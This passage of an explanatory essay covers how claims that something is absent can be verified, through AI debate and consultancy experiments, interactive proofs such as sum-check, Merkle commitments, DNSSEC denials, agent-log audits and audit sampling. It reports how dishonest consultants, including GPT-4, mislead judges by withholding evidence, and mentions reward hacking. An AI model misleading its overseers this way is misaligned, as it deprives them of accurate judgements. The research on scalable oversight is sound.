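| Two-turn debate, opponent only attacks | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Two-turn debate, opponent names a class early | 94.0% | 76.2% |
| Two-turn debate, opponent names a class last | 94.1% | 75.5% |
| Four-turn debate, all three rules | 88.3% to 88.9% | 65.5% to 67.5% |

Debate no longer has an advantage. On whitened clothing, the consultant's accuracy rose from 50.6% with the frozen judge to 75.5% with the trained one. Some of that rise may have occurred because agents facing trained judges searched only 1,296 candidates per image instead of all 58,905. Nobody has clearly explained why four turns did worse than two.

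The trained judges mostly accepted the prover's claim. This worked because the prover had faced a judge that penalised the lies it could detect, so naming the right class was usually the prover's best strategy.

Another set of trained judges couldn't see the prover's class and had to work out the answer from the cells, knowing which debater had revealed each one. In two-turn debates where the opponent only attacked, they were right 92.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for judges who saw the selected cells without knowing who had picked them. In four-turn debates the figures were 85.2% and 73.7%. This fits the argument that a judge should take into account how the evidence was chosen, although the judges may simply have used the information to guess the prover's class.

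Under the second scoring rule, these judges' accuracy fell to about 58%, close to what they get from random cells. The opponent often named the same class as the prover, and then neither side had anything to gain from influencing which cells the judge saw. An overseer who rewards an opponent only for having a better answer could run into the same problem, because an opponent who agrees with the prover has no reason to reveal anything useful.

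In another version, the judge learned only to say whether the prover's claim was correct, which is what a reviewer of an absence claim has to do. This version failed. In ten of 13 runs, the prover named the right class about 10% of the time, no better than chance, while the judge's training score kept improving. The judge could probably score well by rejecting nearly every claim, as long as the prover kept being wrong.

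It is unclear how far these results extend beyond images, because random cells from a picture usually point to the right class, but random lines from a book rarely answer a question about its plot. The judges were small networks, and the agents couldn't argue in words. Letting them attach a one-bit message to each cell made almost no difference. In debate, the opponent also chooses half of the revealed cells and tries to obscure the prover's answer with them, which puts debate at a disadvantage when only four cells are revealed.

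### Quotations from a story the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues gave people a similar task with text. Each question about a science fiction story had two possible answers, and the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. In some sessions the debaters were people, mostly experienced competitive debaters from New York University, and in others they were the AI model GPT-4. The judges were always human and could end a session at any time.

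| | Human debaters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 is bad at arguing for false answers. Debate may therefore become more useful as AI systems get better at deception.

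Human consultants quoted 402 characters per round, more than the 362 that both human debaters quoted together. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant needs more quotations because the judge has no other reason to believe the consultant. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports the same advantage for debate with human and AI judges who couldn't see the text, and that the humans judged better. But the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text. Elasky and colleagues, in their review of this research, take this as a sign that some of the benefit comes from finding the relevant lines, not from better checking. They also report that later experiments with weaker AI judges, on mathematics, coding, logic and images, found smaller gains over consultancy.

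The two sides may find those lines better by cooperating than by competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, AI models work together to find exactly where they disagree and examine the evidence on that point. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

### "It's not in the story"

To prove by quotation that a story doesn't contain a line, a consultant would have to quote the whole story. At 500 characters per turn, that would take about 56 turns for a story of average length. Judges lost 0.05 points for each extra turn, so the 55 extra turns would lose them about 2.8 points. A judge who gave each answer a 50% chance and stopped immediately lost only 1 point.

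Michael and colleagues classified the errors in their debates but had no category for claims that the story doesn't say something. Nobody seems to have measured how often debaters make such claims or how often judges believe them. The closest figures are for evidence that never reached the judge. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence.

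The published transcripts contain several claims of absence, but these are only anecdotes, some of which Michael and colleagues picked for being interesting. One consultant claimed that women appear in a story only as servants and offered to paste in the entire story as proof, then realised that it was 6,500 words long, not 6,500 characters. The judge accepted the claim with 98% confidence, but remarked that "for all i know key ev could have been left out". In another session, the judge asked GPT-4 to argue for the other answer, and it replied that the story contained no evidence for it. The judge then moved to 99% confidence. Both judges were right, but neither had seen anything that ruled out the alternative.

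Another judge was misled by a consultant who left out evidence. The question was why a Russian spy in a story called *The Cool War* sells weapons to two Cubans. He wants to use them as scapegoats, but the consultant argued that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans are later arrested, and claimed to be unable to think of anything else. The consultant didn't mention a scene in which the spy plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge, still suspicious, asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but the scene is in the middle. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. In a debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the line about the invoice, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer.

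Opponents didn't always help this much, because judges didn't always draw the right conclusion when a debater failed to produce a quotation. In a debate about who owns an asteroid, one debater claimed that a character's grandfather had bought it. The judge asked for a quotation, got none that showed a purchase, and rightly decided that there probably wasn't one. But in a debate about a story called *Jupiter's Joke*, the dishonest debater, who had to show that aliens trick the hero, admitted having no direct evidence and never quoted a trick. The honest debater said that there was none. The judge still gave the dishonest debater 90%, mainly because the honest one had made a mistake about where some emeralds were hidden.

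An opponent can also present a counterexample that supports neither debater's answer. One question asked for the specialties of two doctors, and the answer marked as correct was "unknown". The opponent quoted a line saying they were medicine and surgery, but had to argue for "blood" and "brain". The judge saw no good evidence for "brain" and chose "unknown". The judge therefore accepted a false claim of absence after reading the line that refutes it, and this counted as a correct judgement.

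### How judges got at the missing lines

The participants discussed their mistakes in regular feedback sessions. One tip for dishonest consultants was to say that the text contains no evidence for the other answer when asked for some. The advice for judges was to ask for evidence that *disproves* the other answer, which is harder to deflect with that reply. Consultants can sometimes provide such evidence. One who had to show that nobody had ordered the execution of two prisoners quoted a passage in which one of them was sentenced to permanent isolation. If a prisoner receives only one sentence, that quotation rules out an execution order.

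Judges also learned to ask for the text around a quotation, or for random parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. The judging interface numbered the position of each quotation, so judges could see the gaps. In one consultancy, about a story in which convicts' bodies are altered for work on other planets, the consultant wrongly argued that the main benefit is superhuman powers. They quoted a line about the advantages of altered bodies that stopped at position 844, and a later passage that began at 866. The judge asked for everything in between. The consultant sent two pieces but left out the words between them. The judge asked again and got "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", the story's name for such a convict. The judge's confidence in the correct answer then rose from 60% to 90%.

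This works because the judge knows exactly which words are missing and the consultant can't fake a quotation. The judge reads a small part of the story in full, but not the rest.

The simplest improvement would be to let the opponent reply. Judges had stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. Both sides write their first statements at the same time, so after one round neither has had a chance to answer the other, and the lack of a rebuttal is not evidence that a claim is true. Michael and colleagues expect that judges will be able to rely more on unrefuted claims as debaters become more skilled. Until then, judges could accept only claims that a debater has positively proved, but they could then accept few claims of absence.

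### A critic who has read the whole answer

"This program is correct" is also an absence claim, because it means no input makes the program give a wrong result. A critic who knows of such an input can name it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) extend their earlier tests of this kind of criticism from code and logic to mathematics. One AI model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. The same model, acting as the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, from which nothing is hidden, then judges whether the solution is right.

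The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Full debate | Critic's opening only | Full consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
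| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

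Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. The exceptions were the smaller Qwen models on both mathematics and code, and gpt-oss on code. Elasky and colleagues found that in the code and logic pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while rejecting about as many correct ones. The critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

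Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from further rounds of argument, which makes sense if the first message already named the failing input.

On mathematics, the comparison with consultancy overstates the benefit of debate. Judges who saw only the solution did better than judges who also heard the proposer defend it, because the defence led them to approve wrong answers. Judges who heard a debate did better than those who saw only the solution in just one of the three mathematics pairings.

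According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. They tested few pairings, and more capable models may simply be better at both.

Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it gets right, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking the solution themselves, as they had been instructed to do.

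Julian Michael, a co-author of the quotation experiments, objected in a comment that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards judges who approve and reject in more balanced proportions. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy also rose, by 2.5 to 10.9 points, in the five pairings where debate had helped. Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the method is just a more elaborate way of grading. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the debates weren't adversarial.

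The second objection matters a great deal for an absence claim, because a critic's silence is weak evidence if the critic gains nothing from a rejection, and no evidence if the critic never gets to speak. In one set-up in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge is told that a debater called Bob wins if Alice's answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, but Bob never appears in the transcript. The judge is instead instructed to put the burden of proof on Alice and to count her solution as incorrect if she relies on an advanced result without proving it.

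## Proofs of absence from a single prover

A reviewer who had 20 readings and heard only from the developer was wrong at least 27% of the time, and the main remedy so far has been to add an opponent. For some absence claims, however, the judge can do without an opponent by asking the prover random questions that it can answer reliably only if the claim is true.

### Two graphs and a coin

A *graph* is a set of dots with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. "These graphs are not isomorphic" is therefore an absence claim, which says that no renumbering works. Here are two graphs with six dots and six lines each:

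- Graph A is a hexagon, with the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1.
- Graph B is two triangles, with the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4.

Every dot in both graphs has two lines, so counting lines doesn't tell them apart. There are 720 ways to renumber six dots, and all of them fail. A judge could try all 720, but two graphs with 100 dots have about 10^158 renumberings. When Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson studied the problem in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), nobody knew of a short certificate that two graphs are not isomorphic. They gave this protocol instead:

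1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The judge renumbers the dots of that graph at random and sends the prover the new list of lines.
3. The prover says which graph the list came from.
4. The judge rejects the claim if the answer doesn't match the coin.

Suppose the coin picks A and the new list is 1–4, 1–6, 2–5, 2–6, 3–4 and 3–5. The prover starts at dot 1 and follows the lines through 4, 3, 5, 2 and 6 back to 1. In a triangle the walk would have returned after three steps, so the list came from A.

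Now suppose the prover makes the same claim about A and a graph C with the lines 1–3, 3–5, 5–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–1. C is also a hexagon, so the claim is false. Six numbered dots can form 60 different hexagons, and a random renumbering is equally likely to produce any of them, whether the judge started from A or from C. The list therefore contains no information about the coin, and the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. It will be right half the time.

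After r rounds with fresh coins, a false claim survives with probability 2^−r. If the judge starts with a 30% suspicion that the graphs are isomorphic, correct answers reduce it very quickly:

| Rounds answered correctly | Chance that a false claim gets this far | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 0.00004% |

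Twenty random readings of the 200 routes lowered the same 30% only to 28%, because a bad route shows up in only one reading out of 200. A renumbering that works, by contrast, ruins the prover's answer to every question.

Theorists judge such a protocol by two properties. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the judge with very high probability. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince the judge except with very low probability, whatever the prover does. In the graph protocol, an honest prover always succeeds and a dishonest one succeeds with probability 2^−r. (Completeness in this sense is a property of the proof method. It has nothing to do with whether a record is complete.)

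The coin is essential because without it the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation, which would then be an ordinary certificate. Goldreich and colleagues point out that interactive proofs with a judge who tosses no coins cover only the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short certificates. The same is true if the judge must *never* accept a false claim. A judge who wants to go beyond NP must therefore tolerate a small chance of being fooled.

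A record of the graph protocol also convinces only the judge who ran it, because that judge knew all the right answers and could have written both sides of the conversation. A second reviewer would have to run the protocol again with new coin tosses.

### Turning a formula into a sum

In 1992, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a protocol now known as *sum-check*. With it, a single prover can show that no assignment of values makes a Boolean formula true. The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol* (2026), a set of lecture notes, uses these translations, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

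- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "a and b" becomes a × b
- "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The polynomial equals 1 for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other assignment. Its sum over all assignments is therefore the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, so proving that there are none means proving that the sum is 0.

Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x) and (not y)", which nothing can satisfy. Its polynomial is

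P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y)

and P is 0 at all four assignments. With two variables the judge could simply check all four, but with 200 there are 2^200. In sum-check, the judge deals with one variable per round by substituting a random number for it, usually one other than 0 or 1.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 97, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 97. The prime has to be larger than the number of possible assignments. Otherwise a formula with exactly 97 satisfying assignments would seem to have none.

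1. The prover claims that the sum is 0. To support this, the prover adds up P over both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, z − z². The judge checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, then draws a random number, say 5. Since 5 − 25 = −20, the prover is now committed to the claim that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20.
2. The prover sends a polynomial for P(5, z), which is −20 + 36z − 16z². Its values at 0 and 1 are −20 and 0, which add up to −20 as they should. The judge draws another number, say 3. The claim is now that P(5, 3) = −56.
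3. The judge works out P(5, 3) from the formula. It is (−7) × (−4) × (−2) = −56, so the judge accepts.

Now drop the condition "not y". The assignment with x false and y true satisfies the shorter formula, so the true sum is 1. A prover who still claims 0 can't send the true first polynomial, 1 − z², because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover has to send a false one, such as the z − z² from before. The table compares the two runs, with the same random numbers:

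| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 0 | 0 (really 1) |
| First polynomial sent | z − z² | z − z² |
| Claim after the judge draws 5 | −20 | −20 (really −24) |
| Second polynomial sent | −20 + 36z − 16z² | −20 + 20z |
| Claim after the judge draws 3 | −56 | 40 |
| Judge's own calculation | −56 | 28 |

The prover's lie passes both checks at 0 and 1, but it leaves a false claim to defend in the next round, and the last claim is one that the judge can check directly. The prover escapes only if the judge happens to draw a number at which the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With n variables, the chance of being fooled is therefore at most

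n × d ÷ (size of the prime)

which is 4/97 here, or about 4%. A larger prime makes it as small as the judge likes. The judge must draw each number only *after* receiving the polynomial, because a prover who knew that 5 was coming could send a polynomial that is false everywhere except at 5.

In the earlier debate about a formula with 200 variables and 1,000 three-part clauses, the judge had to read about 40 bits. In sum-check, the judge has to read the same formula and 200 polynomials, which have about 3,200 coefficients in total and take up roughly 80 kilobytes. The judge's chance of being fooled would be below 1 in 10^50. The prover's task is much harder, because each value of the first polynomial is a sum over 2^199 assignments. A prover who knows only that the formula can't be satisfied might be unable to carry out the protocol.

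Every question in coNP can be reduced to unsatisfiability, so sum-check gives an interactive proof for every absence claim in that class. Adi Shamir extended the method to everything in PSPACE, the same class that a polynomial-time judge can decide in Irving and colleagues' debates. So adding an opponent doesn't, in principle, let such a judge settle more questions, but it can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read.

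Sum-check doesn't help the reviewer of the 200 routes. In the last step, the judge calculates P at a random point, which is possible because the judge has the whole formula. The reviewer could treat the routes as a table of 200 bits and build a polynomial from it, but the polynomial's value at a random point would generally depend on every bit, so the reviewer would have to read all 200 routes to calculate it.

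### Committing to a list

A judge who can't see the whole list can still make the prover fix its contents before the judge asks about them. The prover does this by publishing a short string called a *commitment*. According to *Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Micali, Rabin and Kilian, 2003), the commitment must reveal nothing about the contents until the prover opens it, and it must prevent the prover from changing them.

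The simplest version uses a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a fingerprint of, say, 32 bytes. Two different lists can have the same fingerprint, but a good hash function makes it infeasible to find such a pair. A prover who has published a fingerprint is therefore stuck with one list. (A bare fingerprint doesn't hide a list that the judge can guess, because the judge can hash the guess and compare.)

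To open one entry without revealing the rest, the prover arranges the fingerprints in a *Merkle tree*:

1. The prover hashes each entry of the list. These hashes are the bottom row.
2. The prover joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get the next row up.
3. The prover repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left, and publishes it.

To open an entry, the prover shows the entry and, for each row below the root, the hash that its branch was paired with. The judge recombines them and checks that the result equals the published root. A million entries need 20 rows of pairing, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so opening one entry takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

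The earlier proof that "invoices/export" is missing from an alphabetical list now takes two openings, of "invoices/delete" and "invoices/list". The judge can tell the positions of these two entries from whether each hash joined on the left or the right. The proof takes at most 1,280 bytes plus the two entries for a list of a million entries, and 1,920 bytes plus the two entries for a list of a billion.

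As before, somebody has to check once that the list is in order, unless the prover uses a design in which the order can't be wrong. Micali and colleagues give every possible item a fixed place in the tree, which depends on the item's hash. To prove that an item is absent, the prover shows that its place is empty.

These proofs are weaker than the earlier ones in one respect. With sum-check, even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a low probability of fooling the judge, but here a prover with enough power could find two lists with the same fingerprint. Micali and colleagues note that no short commitment can avoid this, because strings of a fixed length can't uniquely identify every list when lists can be any length.

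### Signed denials on the internet

The Domain Name System (DNS) uses the same idea to prove that names don't exist. When someone types a name into a browser, a program called a resolver queries a name server for the matching address. An attacker who could forge the reply "no such name" could make a real site unreachable. The DNS security extensions, DNSSEC, therefore attach digital signatures to replies, including denials.

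*Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains why signing a denial is awkward. The designers wanted the owner of a zone, a section of the name system, to sign everything in advance and keep the signing key off the servers. But nobody can sign a denial in advance for every name that doesn't exist. A single all-purpose denial wouldn't work either, because an attacker could reuse it to deny names that do exist.

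The owner signs the gaps between names instead. Suppose a zone contains only its top name and the names *a* and *d*. The owner sorts them and signs three records, called NSEC records:

- After the top name comes *a*.
- After *a* comes *d*.
- After *d* comes the top name again.

A resolver that looks up *b* receives the second record, which shows that *b* doesn't exist. An attacker can replay that record when someone looks up *c*, but this does no harm because *c* doesn't exist either. Each record also lists the kinds of data stored under its first name, so the record whose first name is *a* can prove that *a* exists but has no data of the requested kind.

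The untrusted prover here is the server or anyone who tampers with its replies. The resolver trusts the owner, whose signature certifies the order of the list, so it doesn't have to check the order itself.

But every denial reveals two names that do exist. Someone who asks for *b* learns about *a* and *d*, and can then ask about a name just after *d* to find the next one, repeating this until they have listed the entire zone. Laurie, Sisson and colleagues (2008), in *DNS Security (DNSSEC) Hashed Authenticated Denial of Existence*, warned that spammers could use such a list to guess e-mail addresses. It could also help people collect personal data about the names' owners, data that many registries may be legally required to protect.

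Their replacement, NSEC3, sorts hashes of the names rather than the names. The resolver hashes the name it asked for and checks that the result falls in a gap between two signed hashes. An eavesdropper who collects the hashes can't reverse them directly but can hash millions of likely names offline and look for matches.

NSEC3 also has an option, called Opt-Out, that weakens the proof to save large registries a lot of signing. They can leave the names of unsigned sub-zones out of the chain. A flag on the record shows that the record's gap may contain such names, so the gap no longer proves that nothing is there.

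*Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (2025), a newer standard by Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, stops the leak by having servers sign each denial on demand. Each record covers only the queried name, so it reveals no neighbours. But the servers need the signing key, so an attacker who breaks into one could sign false denials. Vcelak, in a draft for a further method called NSEC5, writes that every other DNSSEC mechanism either stops being trustworthy when a server is compromised or lets outsiders list the names offline.

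### Proving absence without showing the neighbours

The developer may have the same objection to opening "invoices/delete" and "invoices/list", particularly if the judge works for a customer. Micali and colleagues' *zero-knowledge sets* remove this leak. The prover publishes a short commitment to a set and can then prove whether any item the judge names is in it. The judge learns nothing else, not even an upper limit on the set's size. Formally, the judge could have produced equally convincing-looking messages after hearing only "yes" or "no" from a trusted party.

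With 256-bit hashes, the tree has 2^256 places, and almost all of them are empty. The prover builds only the branches that lead to real items and closes off each empty branch with a fake commitment, which the prover can later open to any value. When the judge asks about an absent item, the prover builds the missing branch down to the item's empty place and opens the fake commitment to match that branch. The judge always sees a full-length path and can't tell where the real tree ended.

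A prover should not be able to use these fakes to deny an item that is really there. A proof that the item is present must include, for each commitment on the path, a number showing that the commitment is genuine. To prove both presence and absence, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash or solve a *discrete logarithm* problem, and cryptographers believe that both are infeasible. *Mercurial Commitments with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Chase, Healy and colleagues, 2009) later described the underlying device in general terms. A mercurial commitment has "soft" openings, which don't bind the prover but can't conflict with a real opening.

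The privacy requires extra computation. For 256-bit hashes, checking a proof takes about 512 hashes and 512 modular exponentiations, which are much slower than hashes. Checking two neighbours in a plain Merkle tree of a million entries takes about 40 hashes.

### The record and the world

All of these methods prove that something is absent from a formal object, such as a formula, or from a record that the prover has committed to. They don't prove that the record is complete. A developer who leaves route 143 off the list of routes can give a valid proof, a few hundred bytes long, that the list doesn't contain it, even though the server still handles requests to that route.

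A second gap affects claims like "no route is bad". A membership proof covers only one named item, and the reviewer doesn't know which item to name. The developer could get round this by labelling each route "guarded" or "unguarded" and sorting the list so that any unguarded routes come last. If the last entry is labelled "guarded", so are all the others. But this proves only how the routes are labelled, and the developer, who wrote the labels, could have mislabelled a route.

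*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap in the logs of AI agents that work together. In its main example, a purchasing agent learns that someone has revoked the approval for an order, and it must cancel the order by a deadline. If the log contains no cancellation, either the agent never cancelled or the system didn't record cancellations. The method therefore has three verdicts: no violation, violation and undetermined.

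An AI model first searches the log page by page for a valid response. A page without one counts only as a finding about that page. To conclude that there was no response at all, a program needs a *negative-search certificate*. It checks that

- the search covered every event in the supplied log,
- each page has exactly one completed review, with a negative result, and
- the deadline is an event that exists in the log.

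In a small constructed example, a user says to approve a supplier only if its eligibility has been verified. One agent notes that it assumed the supplier was eligible because it couldn't verify this, another approves the supplier on that basis, and the log ends at the final checkpoint. The certificate covers all four events on one page and records that no correction was found, so the verdict is a violation. Changing the number of completed page reviews from one to zero makes the certificate invalid and the verdict undetermined.

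This certificate shows that the *scan* was complete. Yu and colleagues treat complete *capture* as a separate requirement, because reading every line of a log doesn't show that the log recorded every channel through which the agent could have acted. They require evidence that the system recorded the relevant channels and the links between events, that the order of events is reliable, and that it is clear which agents could see what. Recording must also have continued until a known deadline. If any of this is missing or unknown, a search that finds nothing can't establish a violation.

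A successful cancellation, by contrast, can establish compliance without a complete record of everything else. But it has to remain in force until the deadline, and the claim that nothing undid it before then is another claim of absence. In one of their test cases, two logs record the same security repair, but one also records a later event that undoes it. If the logs kept only the repair, nobody could tell the two runs apart.

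To measure how much such gaps matter, they built pairs of runs and had people label them. In 398 pairs, one run complied and the other didn't. Removing one kind of evidence, such as whether a message reached its recipient, made 82% of these pairs look identical. Restoring it made 98% of those distinguishable again. They chose what to remove, so these figures don't show how often real logs have such gaps. When they removed confirmations and other intermediate events from logs, their own system reported "no violation" in 25 of the 76 cases where the correct verdict was "undetermined".

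A judge can sometimes show that a record is insufficient by constructing a second history that fits the same record but has a different right answer. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), a study of how AI agents remember past events, does this with event logs. It changes an event that the AI can't see, then confirms that the right answer changes while the visible text stays identical byte for byte. Any answer based on that text alone is therefore wrong in at least one of the two histories.

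The same study also describes when a log *is* sufficient. One way is for the log to include a marker stating that it is complete, though somebody has to vouch for the marker. Another way works for questions about events up to a cut-off time. If the visible log starts at the beginning, has no gaps, is in chronological order and includes an event from after the cut-off, then it contains every event in the source log up to the cut-off. This is the sorted-list argument again, and it fails if the AI sees only scattered excerpts.

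The record must also be complete for the exact scope of the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests AI models on such inferences, tells them to answer "no" only if this condition is met. For example, a full list of the public routes in March can't prove that an internal route didn't exist, or that a public route didn't exist in April.

The DNS mostly avoids the problem because its records determine which names exist, so every existing name is on the zone owner's list, except those omitted under Opt-Out. A developer can get the same effect by making the application refuse every request to a route that isn't on the committed list. If the developer leaves route 143 off the list, the route stops working. As with a central ownership check, the reviewer then has to make sure that nothing bypasses the refusal. This method doesn't work for payments a company has already made or actions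 an agent has already taken, so someone has to compare the records of them with outside evidence, as auditors do.

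## Random samples and tests for missing items in auditing

Auditors usually draw their own sample of a company's records rather than let the company choose which ones they check. This works well for finding errors that are common in the records. But a sample can't include an item that was left out of the records, so auditors also look for evidence elsewhere, such as bank payments and letters from suppliers.

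### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that m of an application's n routes are bad, and the reviewer reads k routes drawn at random. To find the chance that the sample misses every bad route, imagine placing the bad routes one at a time. The first falls outside the sample with probability (n − k)/n. If it does, n − k − 1 of the remaining n − 1 places are outside the sample, and so on:

P(sample misses all m) = (n − k)/n × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − k − m + 1)/(n − m + 1)

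For 200 routes this gives:

| Bad routes | Chance that 20 random readings miss them all | Readings needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 190 |
| 2 | 81% | 155 |
| 5 | 59% | 90 |
| 10 | 34% | 51 |
| 20 | 11% | 27 |

With 27 bad routes, the chance that all 20 readings are clean drops below 5%. A reviewer who gets a clean sample can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most 26 routes are bad.

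There is a simple approximation for large domains. If a share r of the items is bad, k random draws are all clean with probability (1 − r)^k, which is close to e^(−rk). That equals 5% when rk is about 3, so after k clean draws

upper limit on the share of bad items, at 95% confidence ≈ 3/k

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives a limit of 15% after 20 clean draws and 0.1% after 3,000. The size of the domain doesn't matter, which is convenient for limiting a rate and useless for excluding a single defect. In an application with two million routes, 3,000 clean readings leave room for 2,000 bad ones. (The 95% describes how often the method works: if the share were above the limit, fewer than 5% of samples would be clean. How probable it is that the share is below the limit also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand.)

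All this assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad route on reading it. If the reviewer overlooks one with probability u, the chance of catching a single bad route falls from k/n to (1 − u)k/n, and the rule of three becomes

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ [k(1 − u)]

The AI system ABSENTIA found 19 of 30 known access-control flaws, so its u would be 11/30, or 37%. With that u, the limit after 300 clean results is 1.6% instead of 1%. A second inspector helps only if it catches flaws that the first misses, so running the same AI model twice may add little. An overseer can estimate u by planting flaws and counting how many the inspector reports, though planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones.

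### A debt that is not in the ledger

Suppose a manufacturer's financial year ends on 31 December, when its ledger lists 50 unpaid bills totaling $400,000. A supplier delivered $80,000 worth of parts on 20 December, but the invoice came on 9 January. The clerk entered it under January, and the company paid it on 6 February. The company therefore owed $480,000 at the end of the year. If the staff counted the parts as stock on 31 December without recording the purchase, the accounts also overstate the year's profit by $80,000.

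An auditor could trace each of the 50 entries back to an invoice and a delivery note. This would expose an invented bill, but all 50 bills are real, and the test can't reveal the missing one even though the auditor has checked every entry. To find it, the auditor has to start somewhere else and work towards the ledger:

- The bank statements for January and February show the payment of 6 February. The auditor asks what it was for, finds the delivery note of 20 December, and looks for the debt in the December ledger.
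- The supplier, if the auditor writes to ask what the company owed on 31 December, answers $80,000.
- The warehouse's delivery notes for late December include one for the parts, and no entry in the ledger matches it.

Each of these tests can miss items for a different reason. Bank statements don't help if the company pays after the audit ends, and the auditor can't write to a supplier nobody has mentioned. If the warehouse numbers its delivery notes in advance, the auditor can spot a missing note from the gap in the sequence, but not a delivery for which nobody wrote a note.

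International Standard on Auditing 500, on audit evidence, distinguishes tests for overstatement from tests for understatement. Testing a company's recorded debts can be relevant when the auditor is looking for overstated debts, but not when the auditor is looking for understated ones. To find understated debts, the standard suggests testing later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery reports that match no invoice. AS 1105, the standard for American listed companies, also makes a test's relevance depend on whether it is designed to find overstatement or understatement.

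The usual ways of choosing a sample can make the problem worse. Auditors often pick entries with a probability proportional to their amount, so an unrecorded debt, whose recorded amount is zero, has no chance of selection. An auditor looking for missing debts should write to some suppliers whose recorded balance is zero, particularly those that sell the company a lot.

Auditing standards also limit what auditors can conclude from a missing reply. A *negative confirmation* is a letter that asks the recipient to reply only if a figure is wrong. A supplier who is owed $80,000 and reads that the balance is zero has a strong reason to object, but may never open the letter. International Standard on Auditing 505 warns that a missing reply doesn't show that the letter arrived or that anyone checked the figure, and that people are less likely to correct an error in their own favour. The American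 standard on confirmations, AS 2310, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, doesn't let auditors rely on negative confirmations alone.

### Sampling the discarded pile

One side in a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions of files. Software selects the files that look relevant, people read only those, and the rest are discarded. When that side says it has produced everything relevant, it is claiming that the discarded files contain nothing relevant. In an *elusion test*, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded files to estimate the *elusion rate*, the share of those files that are relevant.

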